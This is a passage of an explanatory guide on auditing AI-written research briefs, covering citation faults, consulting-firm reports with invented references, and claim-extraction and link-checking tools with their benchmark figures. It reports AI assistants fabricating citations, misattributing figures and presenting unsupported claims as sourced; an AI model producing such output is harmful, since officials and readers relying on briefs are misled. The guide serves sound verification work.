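# Checking AI-Written Research Briefs Before a Human Reviews Them

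## What AI research assistants produce and how it goes wrong

An AI research assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that takes a question, searches the web or a collection of documents, and returns a written answer with citations. Those that run many searches, read the results and write a long cited report are called deep research agents. Here, "brief" means any summary, report or literature review that one of these systems writes for a person to use. Officials and consultants order briefs because they have a decision to make and no time to read everything relevant to it. That lack of time also limits how carefully they can review the brief. A software audit, run before a person opens the brief, aims to find the faults that a hurried reader would miss.

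### From search to citation

Most AI research assistants go through roughly the same steps. The assistant turns the question into search queries and gets back lists of pages, each with a short extract. It opens some of those pages, often reading only part of a long one, and keeps notes because a model can only work with a limited amount of text at a time. It then writes the brief from its notes. It adds citations either as it writes each sentence or in a later pass, when it looks for a source to fit a sentence that already exists.

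Things can go wrong at any of these steps. Search tends to return what other sites link to and copy most, so it may find an old guideline but miss its replacement. If it finds nothing on a sub-question, the brief may leave that sub-question out without saying so. When reading, the model may take a number from the wrong row of a table, or rely on the extract without opening the page. Note-taking strips qualifiers, so "up to 30% in a two-street pilot" becomes "30%", and the date of the figure is often lost too. When writing, the model combines notes from pages that disagree and connects them with statements from its training that have no source page.

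Invented references, the fault that newspapers cover most, come from the citation step. A language model can generate a reference as it does any other text, by producing a likely sequence of words. The result can combine a real author and a real journal with the title of a paper that doesn't exist. Journalists call this a hallucination, the usual term for anything a model makes up.

### The faults, and an invented brief

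An audit checks the brief's claims, which are statements that evidence could show to be true or false. A claim is unsourced if it needs a source and the brief gives none. Other claims may cite a source that does not exist, or a real source that does not support them. Whether a claim counts as supported can depend on whether the checker compared it with the cited source or with the wider literature. A claim can be true according to the wider literature even though the page cited in its footnote is about something else, and a false claim can accurately repeat its source.

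A superseded source is a real source whose content was once valid but has since been replaced, withdrawn or overruled. A contradiction is a pair of claims that cannot both be true. An unmarked gap is something that should be in the brief, or at least in a list of what the assistant could not establish, but is in neither.

Suppose a town council asks an assistant whether to replace its street lights with LEDs and gets back a brief of 40 claims. The town, the brief and every source it cites are invented for this example. Here are six sentences from the brief.

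| Claim | Sentence in the invented brief | Source it cites | What an auditor would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The town has 4,200 street lights. | Town asset register, March 2026 | Sound. The register has the same number. |
| 9 | Most residents want the new lights. | None | Unsourced claim. |
| 11 | Replacing all the lights would cost $2.1 million. | Supplier's quotation, May 2026 | The figure is in the quotation, but it contradicts claim 36. |
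| 14 | A neighbouring town cut its street-lighting electricity by 60% after switching to LEDs. | That town's energy report, 2025 | The source does not support the claim. In the report, 60% is the share of lamps replaced; electricity use fell by 38%. |
| 22 | National guidance recommends full brightness all night on residential streets. | National lighting guidance, 2016 edition | Superseded source. The 2024 edition recommends dimming after midnight. |
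| 36 | The town can replace all its lights for $1.5 million. | Council budget paper, April 2026 | The figure is in the paper, but it contradicts claim 11. |

The council also asked what the new lights would cost to maintain. None of the 40 claims deals with maintenance, and the brief has no note that the assistant looked and found nothing.

Comparing every cited source with the sentence that cites it would catch only one fault in the table, claim 14. Claim 9 has no source to open. Claim 22 matches the edition it cites, and each of the two prices matches its own document. The maintenance costs are missing, so there is no sentence about them to check.

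### Faults that reached readers

KPMG, one of the "big four" accounting and consulting firms, published a report in October 2025 on customer service and "agentic" AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks on its own. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, found the report through an automated search and had an in-house expert check its references. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, only five of the 45 citations accurately point to real sources. Another 28 refer to real sources but have paraphrased titles or invented details, and the other 12 are too vague to trace. The expert judged that 12 of the 33 sources GPTZero could match supported KPMG's text, seven partly supported it and 14 did not.

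A bad reference and an unsupported claim are separate failings. KPMG gave the wrong title and date for a Škoda page, but the page supports what KPMG wrote. Its footnote on the Swiss bank UBS correctly names a real article, but the article contains nothing about AI acting as an agent. KPMG's evidence that the Japanese railway JR East used AI agents was a 2019 press release with no mention of AI. GPTZero also found user numbers for the health platform Doctolib that seemed to date from 2022. It found, too, that KPMG gave 55% as the share of chief executives who rank AI as their top investment, while KPMG's own survey from the same month gave 71%. GPTZero allows that this last discrepancy may have an innocent explanation.

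GPTZero has an obvious commercial interest in finding such errors, but the Financial Times verified its findings and asked the organisations that KPMG had described. The article also ran as Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. UBS called the statements about it "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways confirmed that those about it were "not accurate". KPMG took the report down. In its statement, which appears in City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, the firm said it was reviewing the circumstances and that it expects "human oversight to validate content". KPMG did not say there that AI had caused the errors, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. GPTZero suspects, but has not shown, that nobody at KPMG double-checked the citations.

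A later instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* covered four reports by PwC Middle East. The Financial Times was again the first to verify the findings, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*, and the story reached the wider press on 29 July with The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). Only four citations across the reports met GPTZero's definition of a fake. The larger problem was a PwC framework called Citizen Pulse, which one report presents as already in use by the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia. The footnotes lead to real pages, three of them official government sites, but Citizen Pulse doesn't appear on any of them.

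GPTZero concludes that PwC Middle East seems to have invented a product and its customers. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because a lack of public traces is weaker evidence than a denial from Copenhagen would be, and GPTZero did find signs of PwC surveys under the same name in Australia between 2018 and 2023. GPTZero has stronger evidence that PwC misread a source. Another of the reports put the number of public charging points for electric vehicles in China at 13 million, but the figure in the International Energy Agency outlook that PwC cited is 3.58 million. GPTZero thinks the larger number is a count of electric cars. A link in a third report has a ChatGPT tag in its address, which is good evidence that ChatGPT supplied the link but doesn't show who wrote the text. According to International Accounting Bulletin, PwC Middle East told the Financial Times that it "is updating a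 limited number of supporting citations".

Deloitte admitted more, though it took some weeks. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had commissioned the firm to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations, and received the final report on 4 July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on welfare law, noticed without using any software that the report credited his colleagues with works they had never written. "I work in the area and I know my colleagues' work," he told reporters, according to Cyber Daily.

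Correspondence that DEWR released under freedom-of-information law shows how Deloitte's explanation changed. On 22 August Deloitte proposed to tell the press that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". Five days later a journalist pointed out that the report quoted a federal judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs. By September Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. In a letter, DEWR noted the firm's confirmation that these tools "likely contributed to the errors" and demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte then issued a revised report that disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). In its covering letter, Deloitte described the disclosed use as technical work that the department had agreed to, although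 it had admitted in the correspondence to using AI for citations.

Deloitte's list of corrections makes it harder to accept the firm's continued insistence that its findings and recommendations stand. Six footnotes had cited various pages of an invented book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, and Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same real book chapter. If one chapter can replace them all, the sentences above those footnotes probably did not come from a source in the first place. The line-by-line check in the DEWR papers also found superseded material. For example, Deloitte cited the 2014 version of a government risk policy that the Department of Finance had updated in November 2022.

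Much the same happened in Canada, where The Independent, a local news outlet, found references to non-existent papers in a $1.6 million health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*). Some of the papers were attributed to real researchers who said they had never worked together, according to Paoli (2025) in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. Deloitte Canada replied that AI had not written the report and that staff had used it "selectively" to support a small number of citations.

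A report that EY Canada withdrew in May 2026 contradicted itself, according to AB magazine. Its summary valued the world market for loyalty points at over US$200 billion and said customers had left 30% to 50% of that unused, but a few pages later the report put the unused points alone at more than US$200 billion. New cases have kept appearing. Most recently, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) described an alleged 15 fictitious citations and case studies. These are only the cases that somebody happened to catch, so estimating how often briefs go wrong takes controlled tests.

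### Why run a check before the reviewer reads

On 1 July 2025, three days before Deloitte's final report, an official at DEWR sent the firm a list of twelve "formatting issues" in the draft. Nine concerned broken links in footnotes and three concerned page numbers. The official did not raise the possibility that a cited work did not exist. The email was only part of the department's review, but it fairly represents how people check some 140 footnotes on a deadline. Few reviewers can open every source. Fluent prose with a footnote under every paragraph also suggests that the writer opened them, which gives reviewers little reason to check. Software can follow every link and pick out the ten sentences that most need human review.

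The argument against checking briefs before review is that a passed check may make the reviewer less careful. Experiments with real reviewers are needed to show whether this happens. The risk is greater when the check covers less than the reviewer thinks. In the PwC report on Citizen Pulse, for example, a program that tested only whether cited pages exist would have passed all four footnotes about the governments said to use Citizen Pulse. A reviewer who then read "citations verified" would have been worse off than one with no check at all.

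Any check therefore needs one measure of the errors it misses and another of how often it raises false alarms. Recall is the share of errors that the check finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Suppose eight of the 40 claims in the invented brief are faulty, and a check raises twelve flags, of which six are right. Its recall is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and its precision is 6 out of 12, or 50%.

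F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That gives an F1 of 0.60 for this check. A useless check that flags all 40 claims shows why F1 uses a harmonic mean. It has perfect recall and a precision of 8 out of 40, or 20%. Its ordinary average is 0.60, almost the same as the useful check's 0.625. Its F1 is only 0.33, because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers.

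Vendors tend to quote the number that makes their product look best. GPTZero advertises that its citation checker catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, a recall of 99%. It concedes that false alarms are more common, because the tool flags anything it cannot verify online, but it gives no figure for them. Without that figure, a buyer cannot tell how much time reviewers will spend checking correct citations that the tool has flagged.

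## Listing the claims and finding those without a source

An audit starts by listing the claims in the brief and the source, if any, that the brief gives for each. A program can check only the claims on this list, so any claim left out reaches the reviewer unchecked. The list also shows which claims have no source and so need different treatment later.

### From paragraphs to separate claims

Most extraction programs now use a language model that works through each sentence in a fixed order. In a typical prompt, from *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the model first checks whether the sentence contains anything that evidence could confirm or refute. It then rewrites the sentence to make sense on its own, works out how the parts relate, and splits it. It stops early if it finds nothing to check or cannot determine what the sentence refers to. An auditor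 should record the sentences whose meaning the model could not determine, because a reviewer will struggle with them too.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to fact-check long research reports, lists six kinds of sentence that nobody can verify: headings and signposts, plans for the future, research questions, opinions, bare citations, and speculation about what something might achieve. A program that applied this list mechanically to the invented street-lighting brief might discard claim 11, that replacing all the lights would cost $2.1 million, because nobody has replaced them yet, even though the claim can be compared with a supplier's quotation. Decisions often depend on forecasts of costs and savings, so a statement should count as checkable if evidence could support or contradict it, even if it is about the future.

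Restoring context mostly means replacing pronouns and other words that point elsewhere. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in 1921. Splitting it at "and" leaves a second claim that begins with "He", which the program replaces with Einstein's name. The resulting claim is well formed but still wrong, because Einstein received the 1921 prize in November 1922. In a brief, the missing context is often a place or a date. A checker can't verify "The scheme saved 38% in its first year" without knowing the town and the year.

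The method goes back to FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. They broke model-written biographies into "atomic" facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. SAFE followed in 2024 and replaced Wikipedia with repeated Google searches. VeriScore, also from 2024, added a filter to check only statements that evidence could verify. In 2025 Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson of Microsoft introduced Claimify, which extracts a claim from an ambiguous sentence only when the model's confidence in the correct reading is high. Current extraction prompts still follow much the same steps.

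### Whole sentences or atomic facts

Checking each atomic fact separately helps because a long sentence can contain five of them, and marking the whole sentence "unsupported" doesn't show the reviewer which one is wrong. Long sentences are also less likely to be fully supported. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), fourteen models had to answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and back every claim with a quotation. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59.3% of its claims of fewer than 25 words and 28.1% of those of 35 words or more.

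The case against is that splitting can change what a sentence means. Suppose claim 17 of the invented brief reads: "On main roads, LEDs would reduce glare and halve electricity use." It cites an engineer's survey, also invented, which found savings of 50% on main roads and 30% on residential streets. The claim is correct. A program that cuts at "and" produces two pieces:

- On main roads, LEDs would reduce glare.
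- LEDs would halve electricity use.

The second piece leaves out "on main roads". A verifier, a program or model that judges individual claims against evidence, would compare it with the survey and report an error that isn't in the brief. The omission can also hide a real error. If the survey had found a 50% saving across the whole town but only 40% on main roads, claim 17 would be wrong, but the shortened piece would pass.

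*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tells the model to separate only facts that are truly parallel, and to leave a complex sentence whole if splitting would damage its meaning. Huang and colleagues check whole sentences to avoid errors from bad splitting, and they count a sentence as contradicted if any part of it is. A reasonable compromise for a brief is to check the pieces but keep the original sentence next to each one, so that the verifier and later the reviewer can see any condition lost in the split. Error rates from split and whole sentences are not comparable, because splitting changes the number of claims. The invented brief has 40 claims if each sentence counts once, and more if a program splits sentences such as claim 17.

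*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for deep research reports, compared the claims models extracted with lists made by expert annotators. GPT-5.2 found 96.3% of the annotators' claims when given ten sentences at a time. GPT-5 mini, given twenty at a time, cost about a sixteenth as much and found 90.7%, so roughly one claim in eleven never reached the verifier. Both models did worse at separating verifiable claims from the rest, with an F1 of about 80%.

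*Peerify* (2026), which extracts claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, reports an F1 of 0.915 for GPT-5 mini and 0.707 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B, mainly because Qwen3-4B missed more claims. Its developers chose Qwen3-4B anyway, partly because of cost. That may be fine for building a dataset. In an audit, the savings don't seem worth the missed claims, since a later step can repair a badly worded claim but not a missing one.

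### Which sentences a citation covers

Few writers put a footnote on every sentence. By convention, a citation at the end of a passage covers the sentences before it, and human readers apply this rule without thinking. A program needs an explicit rule for how far back a citation applies.

Zhang and colleagues measured how the share of claims with a citation changes with how far back each citation is allowed to reach. They counted a citation as covering the nearest *k* claim sentences before it, but never reaching past the previous citation. For the same GPT-4.1 mini text, 49.6% of claims had a citation with *k* = 1, 71.9% with *k* = 2, and 86.3% with *k* = 5. In one answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a whole paragraph of medical advice and put five citations in a row at the end, so nearly all of it counted as uncited with a low *k*. The choice of *k* made little difference for newer models. Claude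 Opus 5 went from 98.0% to 98.3%, and GPT-5.4 from 99.8% to 100%. But Zhang and colleagues instructed every model to cite every claim, and a research assistant without that instruction may cite far less.

A rule that is too generous about which claims a citation covers can hide unsourced claims. Claim 9 of the invented brief, "Most residents want the new lights", has no source. Suppose the next sentence, claim 10, says that the council received 212 complaints about dark streets last year, and cites the complaints log. With *k* = 2, the log also covers claim 9, which drops off the list of unsourced claims even though 212 complaints are no evidence of what most residents want.

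Han and colleagues decide by meaning instead of distance. A model finds the earlier sentences that a sentence depends on, and the sentence inherits their citations:

V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …

Here C(s) is the set of sources that sentence s itself cites, r₁, r₂, … are the earlier sentences it depends on, and V(s) is the set of sources to check it against. Their example is a passage about solar cells. The first sentence reports laboratory efficiencies above 45% and has a citation. The next sentence attributes the increase to the layering of materials and inherits that citation, as does a sentence in the following paragraph about solar farms needing less land. The final sentence says the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane. It has no citation and depends on no earlier sentence, so it goes into a class for claims with no source.

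Han and colleagues treat an inherited citation as a candidate source, and the claim passes only if a later check finds support there. For claim 9, a verifier would open the complaints log, find no survey of residents, and put the claim back on the unsourced list. An audit probably needs both methods, because the formula uses only earlier sentences and so assigns no source to a sentence whose citation comes at the end of the passage. The audit also has to report the hurricane class separately, because Han and colleagues' verifier opens sources only for claims that have or inherit a citation, and someone auditing a brief wants to see the other claims first.

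### Which uncited statements need a source

Some sentences without a citation don't need one. A prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) requires a citation for any sentence that introduces a concrete fact, a result, a number, a comparison or an attribution. It exempts introductions, transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of claims that already have citations. The exemption for summaries needs care in a brief, because the summary usually comes first and is sometimes the only part anyone reads. It is safer to match each summary sentence to a claim in the body and treat it as unsourced if there is no match.

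In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked reports from three open-source deep research systems, asking first whether a sentence needed a citation and then whether it had one that supported it. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation had a supporting one. The figure was 28.5% for MS-Agent, which uses GPT-5 family models, and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on the small open model gpt-oss-20b. The remaining sentences had either no citation or citations that didn't support them. The test used 20 research questions and left out the contents of tables.

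Hirsch and colleagues had the systems' logs, so they could see where citations had been lost. One AI-Q report states, without a source, that in 1992 Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway expected to keep most of its major holdings. The system wrote that sentence from a note that cited the company's 1992 letter to shareholders, but dropped the citation when it paraphrased the note. In TrajectoryKit's final reports, by contrast, 95% of the errors were statements that its material did not support, often a precise statistic attached to a page that doesn't contain it. Someone reading only the brief may not be able to tell a lost citation from an invented claim, but an auditor who has the research record, meaning the saved searches, pages and notes behind the brief, can often do so in a minute.

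Without that record, the next best thing is the brief's own list of sources. Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTRACE*, built an automated audit that uses it. Their program splits an answer into statements, marks those relevant to the question, and downloads every source that the system lists. GPT-5 then judges whether each source supports each statement. The result is a grid with a row for every statement and a column for every source. An empty row is an unsupported statement:

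Unsupported Statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports / all relevant statements

This measure counts a sentence as supported if any source on the list backs it, regardless of footnotes, so even a sentence with three footnotes can be unsupported. Applied to the list of unsourced claims, it identifies those that only need a footnote because a listed source supports them. The remaining claims may have come from the model's training or been made up.

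The abstract of *DeepTRACE* also mentions "citation necessity", which sounds like a test of whether a sentence needs a citation. The measure that Venkit and colleagues define is called Source Necessity, and it is about the bibliography:

Source Necessity = sources needed to support all the supported statements / all listed sources

If a brief lists five sources and three of them would be enough, Source Necessity is 60%. A low figure suggests padding, but an auditor can't use it to find sentences that lack a needed citation. Venkit and colleagues calculate it with a graph method called minimum vertex cover, which can overcount the necessary sources. If three sources each support the same five statements, any one of them would be enough, but the method counts all three as necessary.

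The audit put 303 questions to public AI search engines and deep research agents, with results as of 27 August 2025.

| System | Unsupported Statements | Source Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Bing Chat search | 23.1% | 50.4% |
| You.com search | 30.8% | 69.0% |
| Perplexity search | 31.6% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4.5 search | 47.0% | 67.3% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 33.1% |
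| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 32.8% |
| You.com ARI | 62.9% | 42.7% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 63.2% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 31.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 5.5% |

No system kept its share of unsupported statements below the 10% that Venkit and colleagues consider acceptable. Most of the deep research agents did worse than the ordinary search engines.

Some of these numbers look doubtful. Only 12.4% of the statements in Gemini's reports counted as relevant. At about 24 statements a report, that is only three relevant statements each, and an error in the sorting step seems more likely. For GPT-5 deep research, GPT-5 web search and You.com ARI, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. The two measures have different denominators, so there is no reason to expect this, and the published table may contain a mistake. About 15% of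 web addresses also failed to load, often because of a paywall, and a statement whose only support is on such a page would count as unsupported. GPT-5's judgments of support correlated with those of human annotators at 0.62, which is moderate agreement. Because of these problems, and because the systems have changed since August 2025, the table is not a sound basis for choosing a research assistant today, but the method is worth copying.

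### Searching the wider literature

When neither the footnotes nor the source list can settle a claim, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Huang and colleagues built a verifier called DeepFact-Eval to look for such evidence. The verifier takes one sentence and the report it comes from, and works as follows.

1. It reads the whole report to establish what the sentence refers to. Older checkers such as VeriScore look only at a few neighbouring sentences.
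2. It writes up to five search queries that approach the claim from different directions.
3. It retrieves documents through Google Search, and a cheaper model summarises each one.
4. It writes follow-up questions for each document, to extract details that the claim depends on and the summary left out.
5. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it can go back to the second step for one more round. Otherwise it gives a verdict of supported, contradictory or inconclusive, with its reasons.

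Much of the checking happens in the follow-up questions. For claim 9 of the invented brief, the searches might find a public consultation in which 61% of respondents favoured new lights. A follow-up question about who responded might show that the town has 9,000 households but sent only 140 replies, most of them from one unlit estate. The verdict on "most residents" should then be inconclusive, even though a summary that included the 61% figure would seem to settle the matter.

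A claim that the brief left unsourced is still unsourced if the verifier finds support for it elsewhere. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that compares deep research reports, has its checker give separate verdicts on the original citation and the fact, and forbids it to use extra sources to "repair" the citation verdict. An audit should also keep the two verdicts separate. If the council's assistant stated something true without a source, the reviewer should see that the claim is unsourced, that the verifier found support, and where it found it.

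To test the verifier, Huang and colleagues assembled DeepFact-Bench, whose test set has 621 claims from 15 reports. The reports came from OpenAI's and Google's deep research products and from an open-source agent running on a Qwen model. Specialists in each field labelled the claims, then revised their labels in several rounds after reading the verdicts of AI checkers. The set includes 120 sentences that the researchers deliberately falsified. Of the remaining claims, 27.0% were unsupported. The researchers had picked claims that were important or already looked doubtful, so this figure is not an error rate for whole reports.

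DeepFact-Eval judged 83.4% of the claims correctly with GPT-4.1 as its underlying model. FIRE, the best of the older fact-checkers, scored 58.5% with the same model, and GPT-Researcher, the best of the general research agents repurposed as checkers, scored 69.1%. With GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are both old by now, so a current model may well do better.

Accuracy does not separate missed errors from false alarms. The study also gives precision and recall, but for *supported* claims. Together with the accuracy, those figures give a rough estimate of how well each checker finds *unsupported* claims, which is what matters here.

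| Checker | Accuracy | Recall: unsupported claims flagged | Precision: flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | about 80% | about 46% |
| FIRE, GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | about 59% | about 47% |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | about 22% | about 93% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | about 75% | about 79% |
| DeepFact-Eval in groups of ten, GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | about 56% | about 76% |
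| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 87.2% | about 80% | about 86% |

SAFE has respectable recall only because it flags so many claims. It accepted just 40.6% of the true ones. Around 40% of the test claims were unsupported, so if a program had flagged claims at random, about 40% of its flags would have been correct. SAFE's 46% is not much better. A program that passed every claim would have been about 60% accurate, slightly better than FIRE.

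The older checkers reject true claims because they compare them only with the short extracts that a search engine returns. They break a sentence into atomic facts and search for each one. This works for a simple fact such as a birthplace, but a sentence in a research report often condenses several pages of a paper or combines two papers, so no extract contains it. When the search finds no match, these checkers tend to label the claim unsupported.

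GPT-Researcher makes the opposite mistake. It accepted 98.9% of the true claims, but a third of the claims it accepted were false. Huang and colleagues attribute this to "fuzzy topical support", meaning that the agent treats documents on the right subject as confirmation. One of their falsified sentences swaps the findings of two real papers on antibiotic resistance in soil. A tool that only checks whether the papers discuss these topics will accept it. Giving GPT-Researcher a larger search budget raised the cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim and slightly lowered its accuracy, to 68.3%.

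The test's final labels may favor DeepFact-Eval, because two of the AI checkers whose verdicts the specialists read while revising those labels were versions of it. Results on datasets from other research groups ease this concern a little. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% of those it was given in Factcheck-Bench, but only 55% in ExpertQA. Specialists then rechecked 30 of the disputed ExpertQA claims without seeing the original label or DeepFact-Eval's verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. That suggests many of the disagreements came from bad labels, though 30 claims is a small sample.

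### What it costs, and which claims to check first

DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1 costs about $1.16 a claim at the prices of December 2025. For a report of 300 claims:

300 × $1.16 = $348

The verifier can also take related claims together, so that they share searches and documents. In groups of ten the cost falls to $0.21 a claim:

300 × $0.21 = $63

The seven-point drop in accuracy, which Huang and colleagues describe as minor, is more serious for an audit because nearly all of it comes from finding fewer errors. Suppose 60 of the 300 claims are unsupported. At the rates in the table, checking claims one at a time would find about 45 of them, and checking in groups would find about 34. Finding the eleven additional errors would cost an extra $285, or roughly $26 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on the brief. It seems cheap next to a $2 million street-lighting contract, and checking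 the 40 claims in the invented brief one at a time would cost only $46.

Time is a limit as well as money, because somebody has to read the flags and a specialist can need hours to settle one difficult claim. Huang and colleagues therefore selected claims for their specialists by importance and risk, and the same procedure would suit an audit with a fixed budget.

Importance runs from 5 to 1. Level 5 claims are essential to the main conclusion. Level 4 claims are direct evidence for level 5 claims, level 3 claims are useful background, level 2 claims are minor context, and level 1 claims are irrelevant. Each level gets a quota of the checks, for example 40% for level 5, then 35%, 20%, 5% and 0% for the levels below. If the council can check 20 of the 40 claims in the invented brief, it checks eight from level 5, seven from level 4, four from level 3 and one from level 2. Both prices for the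 new lights, claims 11 and 36, belong at level 5. The number of street lights, claim 3, probably belongs at level 4, because any total cost depends on it. If a level has too few claims to fill its quota, the other levels get the spare places.

Risk decides which claims to take within a level. A cheap checker goes through everything first. Claims that pass get a weight of 1, and claims that fail or leave the checker unsure get a higher weight, ρ. The chance of drawing claim j from its level is its weight divided by the total weight of the level:

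Pr(j) = wⱼ / Σ wₖ

Suppose level 5 of the invented brief has ten claims, the first-pass checker marks two of them as doubtful, and ρ is 3. The total weight is 8 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 14. On the first draw, each doubtful claim has a 3 in 14 chance of being picked (about 21%), and each of the others has a 1 in 14 chance (about 7%). The claims that passed stay in the draw because the checker can be wrong. Huang and colleagues used an agent called SmolAgents for the first pass, and in their own test it was right only 68.8% of the time.

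An auditor can reasonably choose to always check unsourced claims at levels 5 and 4, since a central claim without a source is suspicious whatever result a cheap checker gives. The sample will then contain a higher share of errors than the brief as a whole, so if eight of those 20 claims are wrong, the reviewer should not conclude that 40% of the brief is wrong. To estimate the brief's error rate, the auditor would also need to check some claims drawn purely at random.

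## Checking that cited sources exist and support the claims

The list of claims pairs each claim with the source that the brief gives for it, so the audit can now turn to the sources. There are five checks, from cheapest to dearest:

1. Does the link open? A program can test thousands of links for almost nothing.
2. If it doesn't open, did the page ever exist? This takes a query to a web archive.
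3. Do the title, authors and date match a real record? This takes searches of bibliographic databases, and often a language model to compare the results.
4. Is it the work that the brief means? Something has to compare the record behind the link with the sentence that cites it.
5. Does the work support the claim? A verifier has to read the source, and a person has to settle the doubtful cases.

Claim 14 of the invented street-lighting brief, that a neighbouring town cut its street-lighting electricity by 60%, passes the first four checks. The link to the town's energy report opens, and the title, publisher and year are right. Only someone who reads the report will discover that 60% is the share of lamps replaced, not the cut in electricity. The quick checks are still worth running first, so that nobody is assigned to read a page that doesn't exist.

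### Dead links and invented links

A web server answers each request with a code, such as 200 if the page is there or 404 if the server has nothing at that address. A 404 alone can't show whether the page is gone or never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) use the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old copies of web pages, to tell these cases apart. Their free tool, urlhealth, is 83 lines of code and sorts links into four groups.

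| urlhealth label | What the tool finds | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LIVE | Code 200 | The page opens. |
| DEAD | Code 404, with an archived copy | The page existed and has gone. |
| LIKELY_HALLUCINATED | Code 404, with no archived copy | The model probably invented the address. |
| UNKNOWN | Any other code, or no connection | Somebody has to look. |

Rao and colleagues collected more than 220,000 links from AI answers to two sets of questions. On the set that compares ten systems, 5–18% of each system's links were dead, and 3–13% were dead with no archived copy, which suggests they were invented. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the lowest share of apparently invented links (3.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent had the highest (13.3%). These ranges are based on only 23,269 links. Most of the rest came from three other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5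 Pro, and 8.2% of those models' links were dead.

The archive lookup helps to show what went wrong. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent were dead, but two thirds of those had an archived copy, so the agent had probably found real pages through an out-of-date search index. None of the dead links from four other OpenAI models had an archived copy, and Rao and colleagues conclude that the models invented them all. But the lookup may have missed real pages, because OpenAI's search tools often add a tracking tag to an address, like the ChatGPT tag in one of the PwC reports, and the archive may hold the page only under the plain address. An auditor should strip such tags before looking up a page.

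Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links "conservative lower bounds", but their evidence doesn't establish that the true rates are at least that high. The Wayback Machine has copied only part of the web, and a real page that it never copied counts as invented once it goes offline, which inflates the rate. They acknowledge this in a footnote, yet elsewhere they cite the archive's incomplete coverage as a reason the rate is too low.

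Their other arguments don't establish that the true rate is higher than 3–13%. They don't count links that return code 403 (access refused) as dead, because the refusal often means only that the site blocks programs. They argue that some of these links may still be dead, but their own follow-up found almost none that were. The main study also counts most other error codes as dead links, including some from pages that were merely busy, which raises the estimate. However, some websites answer every address with a working page, so an invented link can pass as live, which lowers it. The study doesn't measure the net effect of these errors, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

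In an audit, a missing archived copy is therefore only a reason to look further. Suppose the council in the invented example had moved its April budget paper to a new address in June, and no archive had copied the old page. urlhealth would label the old link LIKELY_HALLUCINATED, even though a search for the paper's title would find it in seconds.

### Links that block automated visits

Many sites refuse requests from programs. Between 6.6% and 17.0% of the links from the three newer models in the study returned code 403, mostly from academic publishers. To check links like these, Rao and colleagues used an automated browser that imitates an ordinary one to open 600 links that urlhealth had labelled UNKNOWN. Of these, 32% opened the page, 57% led to a paywall or robot check, and 11% were dead. Among the links that had failed to connect, 48% were dead, compared with 0.3% of those that had returned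 403.

Rao and colleagues add the first two groups together and report that 89% of the links were not dead. That figure is generous, because a robot check shows only that the *site* is working. A publisher's server may block a program before checking whether the page exists, in which case it would also block a request for an invented address on the same site.

When a cited source won't open, it is sensible to wait and try again, then use a normal browser, then search for the work by its title or its DOI, the permanent code that publishers register for an article. If the work exists but nobody can open it, the audit should record "exists, support not checked", because a pass would hide the fact that nobody has read the source and a fail would fill the reviewer's list with articles from respectable journals.

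### Letting the assistant check its own links

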